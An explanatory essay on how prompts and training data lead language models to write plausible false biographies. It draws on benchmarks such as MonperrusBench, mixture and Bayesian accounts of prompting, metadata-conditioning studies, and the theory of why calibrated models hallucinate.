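# How prompts and training data shape the false biographies that language models write

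## What happens when a language model is asked about someone it does not know?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. It is trained on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and can answer questions about many people. Its answers about famous people are usually right. When asked about someone obscure, it may decline to answer, as many current chatbots do, or it may write a fluent biography in which the job, university or year of birth is false. The false details rarely look random and tend to be plausible for that person. Two obvious possible sources are the wording of the question and the training text.

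### Two tests on real people

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, asked on LessWrong, a web forum with a strong interest in AI, how often a fact has to appear in training text before a model learns it. In the thread, *Is GPT-3 already sample efficient?*, he reported typing questions of the form "Who is X?" into GPT-3, the OpenAI model presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). GPT-3 identified several prominent members of the forum's community, but its answer for "Daniel Kokotajlo" was that he was a filmmaker.

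The answer contained no invented facts, but it described the wrong Daniel Kokotajlo, the director of *Apostasy*, a 2017 British drama about Jehovah's Witnesses. The question gave no hint of which man was meant, and the researcher himself remarked that the filmmaker was the better known of the two.

In the same thread, GPT-3 described an Estonian politician as a software developer from Estonia. His name alone may have suggested the country. Lack of fame does not obviously explain the error, since he had about 33,000 Google hits, while many of the names GPT-3 did recognise had roughly ten thousand. The participant who tried his name suspected that GPT-3's training text leaned towards AI and the interests of internet forums. If so, search hits are a poor guide to how much the training text contained about a person.

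It is hard to decide how strictly to mark such answers. GPT-3 placed one participant at the Center for Applied Rationality. The participant thought this "kind of correct", because the center sponsored the LessWrong forum. Kokotajlo counted it as a success because it put the person in the right community, but an employer checking a CV would have marked it wrong.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) ran a more systematic test with himself as the subject. Martin Monperrus is a software engineering researcher who is not widely known, and he knows of no namesakes with whom a model could confuse him. Between April 2025 and early February 2026, he sent the same prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and others, and marked the false statements by hand. Of the 33 models in his full results, thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2,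 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other twenty ranged from one error (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to at least ten (gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI). A preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, and Grok 4 made nine.

| Detail | Truth | What some models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 (GPT-4, gpt-oss-20b) |
| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007 (Gemini 3 Pro preview, Qwen3-32B); 2009 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) |
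| University of doctorate | Rennes 1 | Lille (Qwen3-32B); Bordeaux (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| Thesis topic | Model-driven software engineering | Debugging (Gemini 3 Pro preview); program analysis (Grok 3) |
| Postdoctoral post | TU Darmstadt | McGill (Gemini 3 Pro preview); Gothenburg (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| Software tool | Astor | AstOrGen (Grok 3) |

Most of these errors are close to the truth. The doctorate is off by a year, the university is French but in the wrong city, and the thesis is about the wrong area of software. Other inventions are more flattering, such as a European Research Council grant that three models added but he never won. Grok 4 also added an interest in photography.

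The ranking of models deserves less trust than the list of errors, because Monperrus took only one answer from each model and a raw count of errors favours short answers. The longest biography, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from gpt-5-nano, which had none. Newer models in the same family were not always more accurate. GPT-5 made no errors in August 2025, GPT-5.1 made two in November, and GPT-5.2 made none in December. The answer from another model, Qwen3-235B, was that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepted this as true and noted that it left him without a biography.

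This also happens outside biography. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a test from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and found that models still make plausible but unsupported claims. Biographies are convenient to study because their parts (birthplace, education, occupation) are so standard that one can see exactly which of them are wrong.

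### From a question to a continuation

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A common English word is usually a single token, while less common strings break into several. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a twelve-word German title that comes to 27 tokens. An unusual surname will generally break up in the same way, so each piece may be common in the training text even if the full name never occurs there.

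Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities add up to one and form the conditional distribution, called "conditional" because it depends on the text so far. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, and now "the" gets 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program generates a whole biography the same way, with each token depending on the prompt and on everything the model has already written.

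A language model answers a question the same way it continues any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", then "Charles" is a very probable next token, and "Darwin" is very probable after that, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and a great deal about Darwin. The model does not look anything up unless a developer has connected it to a search engine or a database. Whatever it stored about Darwin during training can affect the output only by making some tokens more probable than others.

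To pick the next token, the program can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or sample one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture illustrates the difference with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France". Pure sampling, which occasionally picks a very improbable token, gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Sampling only from the most probable tokens, up to 90% of the total probability, gives a remark about the city's stunning architecture.

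A setting called temperature, T, moves the program between these extremes. The model first computes a score s(w) for each token w, and the lecture's formula turns scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. At T = 1 this is the model's own distribution. Dividing by a smaller T stretches the differences between scores, so the favourite gains. In the "thanks for" example, taking those four words as the whole distribution, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02. A temperature of 2 flattens things out, to about 0.35 and 0.15. Temperature zero, by convention, means greedy decoding.

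Monperrus set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. In those runs the model output its most probable token at each step, so random sampling cannot explain the false universities and dates. High temperatures add errors, as de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but lowering the temperature helps only if the most probable answer is also the true one.

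The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer gives the model billions of tokens of text and has it predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing together, without labels to separate them.

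Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In an example reproduced by Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, because lists of exercises contain one such request after another. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model, which answers requests. People write sample responses for the model to imitate and then rank its own attempts, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more probable. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that versions of GPT-3 with such training had become the default for its customers. The LessWrong thread came before this announcement, so the filmmaker and the software developer most likely came from a base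 model, although by the time of the announcement OpenAI had been offering the newer versions in a trial for over a year. Almost all of Monperrus's tests used chat models.

The developer of a chat model usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. The one for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. Strictly, "prompt" means the system prompt and the question together, and the model uses both when it computes its first probability.

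### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers usually call a plausible false statement by a model a "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, think this is the wrong term to borrow from psychiatry, because a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which describes how some patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome fill gaps in memory with false but coherent details, without meaning to deceive. They admit that the word is less familiar and less vivid, and that any term taken from human illness may make software sound more human than it is. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation", but they limit the comparison to visible behaviour, since the underlying processes have little in common.

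If a model repeats an error from its training text, it is misinformed, and De Boer and colleagues would not call that confabulation. The filmmaker answer is not confabulation either, since it was a true statement about a different man. The Estonian software developer answer does seem to be confabulation, assuming that no web page had ever given the politician that job.

Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In its example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. By that standard, a model that put Monperrus's birth in 1978 on every run would be making a different kind of mistake. The wider sense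 is more practical for false biographies. It covers any plausible invention that takes the place of a missing detail, whether or not the invention changes from run to run.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) gives a book-length example. In the summer of 2025, Heather Renze had OpenAI models draft 366 daily entries in the first person about her own life. The documented inputs were a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day. An audit then compared the anecdote in each entry with her memoirs, published writing and talks, and confirmed only 12. Another 227 entries used a real person, employer or setting in a scene that the audit judged to be invented, and 19 contradicted the record. Several entries gave her children she does not have, and several gave her an invented career in ocean sailing. The exact split is uncertain because another language model did the grading,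 and later raters put the share of entries with real settings and invented scenes anywhere from 43% to 82%. Anecdotes that no document confirms may also have happened. Still, the entries show the same mixture of real settings and invented details as Monperrus's table.

The prose does little to help readers spot a false biography. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) compared true and hallucinated outputs in several standard test sets and found that the hallucinated ones were more story-like and more coherent.

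### Ilario Pestovane

Real people are difficult test subjects because an outsider can rarely be sure what the training text said about them. Some forgotten page may really have called the Estonian a software developer. Using an invented person removes that doubt. Ilario Pestovane does not exist, and no document records his birthplace or profession. Suppose someone asks a model who he is, and the continuation begins "Ilario Pestovane is an Italian composer, born in Naples in 1958". The model cannot have memorized any of these details about him, so they need another explanation.

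The notation for the conditional distribution shows where to look. Each token comes from

p_θ(next token | prompt, text so far)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The training data acts through θ, which stays fixed once training ends. The prompt acts from the right-hand side of the bar, and anyone can change it from one question to the next. This suggests two kinds of experiment. One keeps the model and rewrites the prompt, for instance by putting a list of marine biologists in front of Pestovane's name, and checks whether the composer becomes a biologist. The other keeps the prompt and changes the training text, say by training a second model on documents in which names like his belong mostly to footballers.

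A single answer is not enough to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the training data. The prompt supplies the name "Ilario", but the model associates it with Italy only because of the words that appeared near it in the training text. De Boer and colleagues list missing information and vague prompts among the conditions that lead a model to confabulate, and the question "Who is Ilario Pestovane?" meets both.

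## How does a prompt narrow what the model draws on?

A model's training text mixes encyclopedia entries, obituaries, match reports, product reviews and forum arguments. Someone who reads the first line of a document can usually guess which kind it is, and the guess affects what they expect to read next. Probability theory can describe a language model's predictions in the same way. Call the kind of document z. Then

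p(next | prompt) = Σ_z p(z | prompt) × p(next | z, prompt)

where the sum runs over all kinds. The first factor, p(z | prompt), is the share of kind z: the probability that text starting like the prompt comes from a document of that kind. The second factor is the probability of the next token if the document really is of that kind. The shares add up to one, so a prompt that raises one of them must lower others. In this sense a prompt narrows what the model draws on.

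*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A few Reddit-style sentences in the prompt can increase Reddit's share of what the model draws on so much that the model enters a "Reddit mode", and whoever writes the prompt controls whether this happens.

The shares themselves follow from Bayes' rule:

p(z | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | z) × p(z)

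Here p(z) is how common documents of kind z are in the training text, and p(prompt | z) is how likely such a document is to contain the words of the prompt. The training data therefore determines how strongly each phrase counts as evidence for each kind of document, and the user chooses the phrases.

The mixture formula is true of the training text by definition, however one divides the documents into kinds. It is much less obvious that a trained network follows the formula, since nobody gives the network a list of kinds and it might have learned something cruder.

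### A man born in Naples

There is a Naples in Italy and another in Florida. Suppose a model has to continue the words "Pestovane was born in Naples," and only two kinds of document affect the continuation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | European biography | US local news |
|---|---|---|
| Share, given the prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability that "Italy" comes next | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Probability that "Florida" comes next | 0.02 | 0.8 |

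The formula gives "Italy" a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71 and "Florida" a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25.

Now suppose the prompt begins "High-school golfer Ilario Pestovane", and that this description is twenty times more likely in US local news than in a European biography. The odds of European biography to US local news change from 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.7 to 6, which gives shares of about 0.10 and 0.90. If the description has no other effect, the probability of "Italy" falls to 0.23 and that of "Florida" rises to 0.72.

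With greedy decoding, the first prompt always produces Italy and the second always produces Florida. Switching the answer takes much less than a factor of twenty. Any description more than about 3.3 times likelier in US local news puts Florida ahead, so a gradual change in the shares can cause a sudden change in the answer. The chosen word then acts as further evidence about the kind of document.

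Both answers are false. The golfing description changes the model's answer even though it contains no facts about his birthplace. The false details in Monperrus's biographies would fit the same pattern if the models correctly identified him as a French software researcher and then gave him a university and a thesis topic typical of that group.

### Learning a pattern from examples

The best-known mathematical treatment of this idea concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with biographies. When the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

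This is a little surprising, because the prompt does not look like ordinary text. A typical Wikipedia biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt goes from name to nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues propose that the model still detects the pattern the lines share with biographies, and that this pattern makes a nationality the likely next word.

In their theory, each document has a hidden "concept", which corresponds to z. The likelihood of a prompt's n examples under a wrong concept, divided by their likelihood under the right one, is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's share of the probability shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. With invented numbers again, if each example is four times as likely under the right concept, three examples favour it by 64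 to 1 and ten by about a million to 1. Similarly, each entry in a list of marine biologists before Pestovane's name would make another marine biologist more probable.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Each training document follows one concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each.
- The language model has learned the distribution of these documents exactly.
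- The prompt's concept is one of those in the training text, and every concept has some prior probability.
- Under the prompt's concept, no token and no move between states is impossible.
- A separator, such as a line break, marks off the examples. Only special states emit it, and it is not much likelier under one concept than another.
- Each example starts roughly as text after a separator would start in a training document.

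The unnatural jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", obscure evidence about the concept, so each example must also carry more evidence than the jumps obscure. If it does, the model's answer becomes the best possible one for the task as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples help because jumps then make up less of the prompt.

Real documents are not hidden Markov models, so Xie and colleagues also built an artificial language in which the theory's assumptions about text hold. It had five concepts and 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens. Small networks trained on it predicted more accurately when prompts contained more and longer examples, as the theory implies. More examples did not help when the training text contained only one concept, when it had random transitions between tokens, or when the prompt followed a concept absent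 from training. At least in this experiment, a prompt could select a pattern the network had already learned but could not supply a new one.

The theory did not account for some results. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Networks with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well, but the 16-layer network was right on 85% of the prompts and the 12-layer network on 81%.

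### Simulators and predictors

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have debated another description of the same behaviour, the "simulators" account. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which carry any starting state forward in time. The prompt is the starting state, the text that follows is a run of the simulation, and the people who speak or write in that text are "simulacra". The model is distinct from any character it produces, just as physical laws do not share the aims of the creatures they govern. On this account, a simulated encyclopedia writer wrote about the composer born in Naples. A different prompt would produce a different writer, with other beliefs about Pestovane or none at all.

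In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt (2023) argues that the model does not run one particular simulation. He gave an OpenAI model the start of a news story in which someone sees the politician John McCain bartending at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. It presumably did not assign such a high probability to any one *Onion* writer or date. The model's probability is spread over possible sources, as in the mixture formula.

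His other objection is that low prediction loss does not guarantee that a model's own text resembles its training text, let alone that the model simulates whatever produced that text. Prediction loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For each token, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model could have an extra token in its vocabulary that never occurs in real text. If the model gave this token a probability of 1% at every step until it appeared, then repeated it forever, the loss on real text would rise by only about 0.01 per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens would almost certainly contain the extra token, and everything after it would be junk. Greenblatt adds that the argument fails for a model with perfect loss, but no real model has that.

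Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models learned to do it by thinking as people do. A model could predict a biographer's next word without anything inside it that corresponds to the biographer.

Defenders can accept much of this. In a reply to Greenblatt, Charlie Steiner wrote that the account goes wrong when people take it to mean a simulation of physical reality, and that it is better to treat the text itself as what evolves. On that reading, the account is a useful reminder that the model and its characters are different things, but it does not explain what the network computes. The mixture formula does not require a simulation either.

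In the theory of in-context learning, too, a low loss does not guarantee correct behaviour. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) proves this in the setting of Xie and colleagues. For any tolerance, however small, and long enough prompts, there is a model that matches the training distribution to within that tolerance and still gives the wrong answer. This is possible because lists of unrelated people are so rare in the training text that mistakes on them barely increase the loss.

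They also trained a network on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, then gave it prompts in which an a came after a b. It still balanced the two letters 43.7% of the time. The researchers trained two other networks to do better or worse on such prompts. These networks had the same loss on ordinary strings but very different success rates on the prompts. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether real models narrow their predictions as the formula describes. Researchers have to change the apparent source of a text and look at the output.

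### Same text, different source

*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a blog post from July 2020, describes an early informal test. Every prompt gave the same invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and only the sentence above them changed. One version described the piece as an award-winning short story, and another as a short story. A third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the last attributed the story to a fan-fiction website.

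The blogger generated the stories at a temperature of 0.75 and published the first five from each prompt, leaving out four outputs that were not stories, such as a copyright notice. In one "award-winning" story, crowds gather to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one fan-fiction story, children find strange creatures in the ground, and scientists tell the parents that the creatures are cockroaches. The fan-fiction stories also had more spelling and grammar mistakes.

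The blogger had predicted this ranking and was the only judge, and five stories per prompt is very few. Some stories also don't fit the pattern, since the fan-fiction prompt produced a competent one about a space-station commander. Still, GPT-3 had no facts about Vickersonik in any version of the prompt, and the opening sentence seems to have changed the kind of writer it imitated. One of the "award-winning" stories made him its narrator, a ten-year-old named John Huckleberry Vickersonik from a town called Beartowne.

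A more direct method is to put source labels into the training text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text in which every passage began with a code for its source. They could then change the code while keeping the prompt the same. Given "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and about a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, under the code for product reviews. Given "My neighbor is", it continued with "a jerk" under the code for relationship advice and with a threatened lawsuit under the code for legal advice.

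The model also accepted web addresses as labels, including made-up ones. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses, identical except for the year, for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The address for September 2007 produced a story about George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair, the 2014 address produced Barack Obama and David Cameron, and the 2018 address produced Donald Trump and Theresa May.

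These articles are confabulations, and two contain mistakes. Blair had left office in June 2007. The 2018 article has Trump and May meeting for the first time, although they had met in January 2017. The date led the model to a pair of leaders from roughly the right period, much as some of Monperrus's biographies gave him a doctorate from roughly the right year.

Because every passage in training had a code, the researchers could also estimate p(z | prompt), which normally has to be guessed. They computed how probable a sentence was under each code and applied Bayes' rule, treating all sources as equally common beforehand. "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." pointed most strongly to Reddit's legal advice forum, followed by its personal finance forum. The opening of a Shakespeare sonnet pointed to Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. Even adding a full stop to "Global warming is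 a lie" changed the top result from a forum for simple explanations to one for unpopular opinions. Only a handful of these examples were published.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary web text. They put each document's site address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10%. Their main model had 1.6 billion weights. When they generated text with Wikipedia's address as the only prompt, a classifier rated the output as less toxic than text generated with no prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the address of a trivia site than with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

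They also tried labels on a model trained without them. Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic too, though by a smaller amount. Invented addresses chosen to suit each test, such as a quiz site's, raised its average score only from 55.7 to 55.8, compared with 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with addresses. An ordinary model can thus respond to a source label, but adding a respectable web address to a question is unlikely to do much.

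In another version, Gao and colleagues replaced every address in the training text with a random string. The average score after training stayed at 56.7, so a label only needs to show which documents belong together to achieve that score. But for an invented address to steer the model, the model must have learned something from the words in real ones.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the advantage in test scores, possibly because they used different data, models and scoring software. They found that labels for topic and format steered the output but did not speed up training. They could also strengthen a label's influence by computing the scores for the next token with and without the label, multiplying the difference by 1.5, and adding the result to the scores without it.

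Training a model with labels may hurt its performance when the label is missing. Higuchi and colleagues tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) by training models on artificial grammars. Given a short prompt and no label, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of the text than models trained without them. With long prompts, the two did about equally well. "Who is Ilario Pestovane?" is also a short prompt without a label. Training with labels is no longer confined to small research models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training example.

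### Why the best prompt can look wrong

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* that writing a prompt that looks like the text you want, as the mixture view might seem to recommend, can fail even when the mixture formula holds exactly. They studied predictors of coin flips, where they could try every possible prompt and find the best one.

Suppose a predictor is trained on sequences from two coins, used equally often, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 70%. A user wants it to behave like the 70% coin and can show it ten flips. The best prompt is ten heads, even though the 70% coin would produce that sequence less than 3% of the time. Each head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under the 70% coin, so ten heads favour that coin by 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000 to 1. Seven heads and three tails are more typical of that coin, but each tail is only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375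 times as likely under it, so they favour it by 3.5⁷ × 0.375³, or about 340 to 1.

The answer changes with the training data. If the training coins had biases spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the predictor would expect heads about 92% of the time after seeing ten heads. After seven heads and three tails, it would expect heads 67% of the time, which is much closer to the target. Someone who does not know the training mix cannot tell which prompt is better.

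The golfing description works on Pestovane for the same reason as the run of heads. Most US local news never mentions high-school golf, but European biographies mention it even less often, so the phrase is strong evidence of US local news.

A more elaborate test used a game with two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on the play of agents with varying skill, then searched for the eight-move prompt that led to the highest winnings. Demonstrations by the most skilled agent led to lower winnings than that prompt or even a handmade one that chose the better-paying machine almost every time. This casts some doubt on the assumption that a few well-written sample biographies are the best way to get another good one.

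The researchers also tested real language models on film reviews. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts and measured how well each one helped GPT-2 and Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, predict positive or negative reviews. The best prompt for positive reviews was not always positive itself, and it varied between models. The search rarely identified the best prompt with 250 reviews, and finding it half the time took about 1,700. Wenliang and colleagues warn that coin flips are a drastic simplification of language and that they did not fully study the effects of post-training. They measured how well a prompt brings out a chosen kind of text, not whether that text is true.

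## Why does the model guess when the fact is missing, and what does it fall back on?

A prompt can make it clear that the answer should be a date without indicating which date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

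The researchers also asked three chat models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. They dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007, and placed it at three different universities.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to pretraining. They prove that, under certain conditions, a base model will make them even if its training text contains no false statements.

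### How true text leads to false statements

A program that recites random documents from an error-free library never states a falsehood, and neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything. But both fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to estimate how probable any text is, including text outside the library.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. It starts with a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. In the test, half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can be used to classify them without further training. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.

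The proof also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For the proof, the statements above the threshold only need to have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce this match, because if the totals differed, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the model's loss.

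The classifier can go wrong in two ways, and each has a consequence for what the model writes:

- It accepts a share f of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least f, and the model writes them at least that often.
- It rejects valid statements that make up a share q of the training text. In a calibrated model, the statements below the threshold also have a total probability of about q. The valid ones can use up very little of it, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors take the rest.

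The misclassification rate on the test is (f + q)/2, so adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold.

Suppose the training text contains no clue to someone's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. No date passes the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the true date along with the false ones. It misclassifies every valid statement but no errors, for a misclassification rate of one half, and the formula then puts the model's error rate at nearly 1. This matches the model's actual error rate, since it picks a wrong date 364 times out of 365. Spelling is different because a classifier can learn its patterns, and models rarely misspell words.

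Kalai and colleagues' result applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, whether or not it works one token at a time. They therefore don't blame the guess on an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on", even though it leaves the model no safe way to continue.

### Counting the facts that appear once

Turning this into a prediction requires an estimate of how often the model will face a fact that its training text left out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing gets this estimate from the text itself. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance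 that it concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

When a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, a calibrated base model still has to write something, and any date it picks is almost certainly wrong. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share that appears once indicates how many others never appeared. The model may still get the once-seen birthdays right. It could avoid the errors by writing "I don't know" every time, but if it did so much more often than its training text does, it would no longer be calibrated.

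The full theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of once-seen facts, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, with s = 0.2 and a calibrated model, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%. A hundred million guarantee about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

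The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random, is independent of the others, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text and that this text has no errors, though errors would probably lead to more false answers. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use *The Shining* coming out in 1977 as an example of an arbitrary fact, since no rule implies it. A model can, however, work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that comparison. A birthplace falls between these two cases, because a name makes some countries more likely than others.

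An earlier version by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and expressions of uncertainty. It also assumed that unseen facts are about equally probable. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 paper's bound guarantees nothing without that assumption once the training text is large enough.

The theorem also doesn't imply that chat models must make these errors. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make none. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

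Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once affects the rate of false output, using data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. Their simplest models generated film entries that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, in that order. The models chose each item based only on the one before it, so the year depended only on the genre, and a model could easily combine true details into a false entry. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false entries rose from about 0 to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which would explain why the errors did not rise further.

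They then trained small language models further on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. In one model, T5-Small, they deliberately worsened the calibration by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, and false statements fell by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%.

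Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned well. That helps when the prompt leaves the choice of person open, but much less when a user asks about a particular obscure person. T5-Small became hardly any more accurate at completing facts about named people.

Limited memory may cause confident errors even when no fact is missing from the training text. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that has seen every fact and is allowed to treat everything else as false. Facts are rare among plausible statements, and the model has a fixed amount of memory for telling them apart. To accept every fact and only a fraction ε of the false statements, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. When memory is too small, the usual training loss is lowest if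 the model gives high confidence to all the facts and to some false statements. Guo and Li found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models trained on book numbers.

### Base rates first, individuals later

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small model through its training on about 64,000 invented people. Each had a unique name and a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The researchers used 25 sentence patterns for each kind of fact. For each person, the model saw 20 of them in training and was tested on the other five, so it could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

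In a brief first phase, the model learned which kind of answer each sentence needed and how common each answer was. There were 200 equally common universities, so a model that has learned only this gives each one a probability of 0.5%, whoever the sentence is about. The model's predictions then stopped improving for a long time. During this plateau, it could have written a plausible biography of anyone, with a real university and a real city that had no connection to the person. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After the plateau, the model gradually learned which details belonged to whom.

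The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, it began to give confident wrong answers about them. Its loss on these people rose above the plateau level, so it would have done better to keep using the base rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives one wrong university a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining 199. The true university's probability falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the loss rises from 5.3 to 6.2. On average, the model was still less confident about these people than about those it had trained on, so its probabilities contained some sign that the facts were missing.

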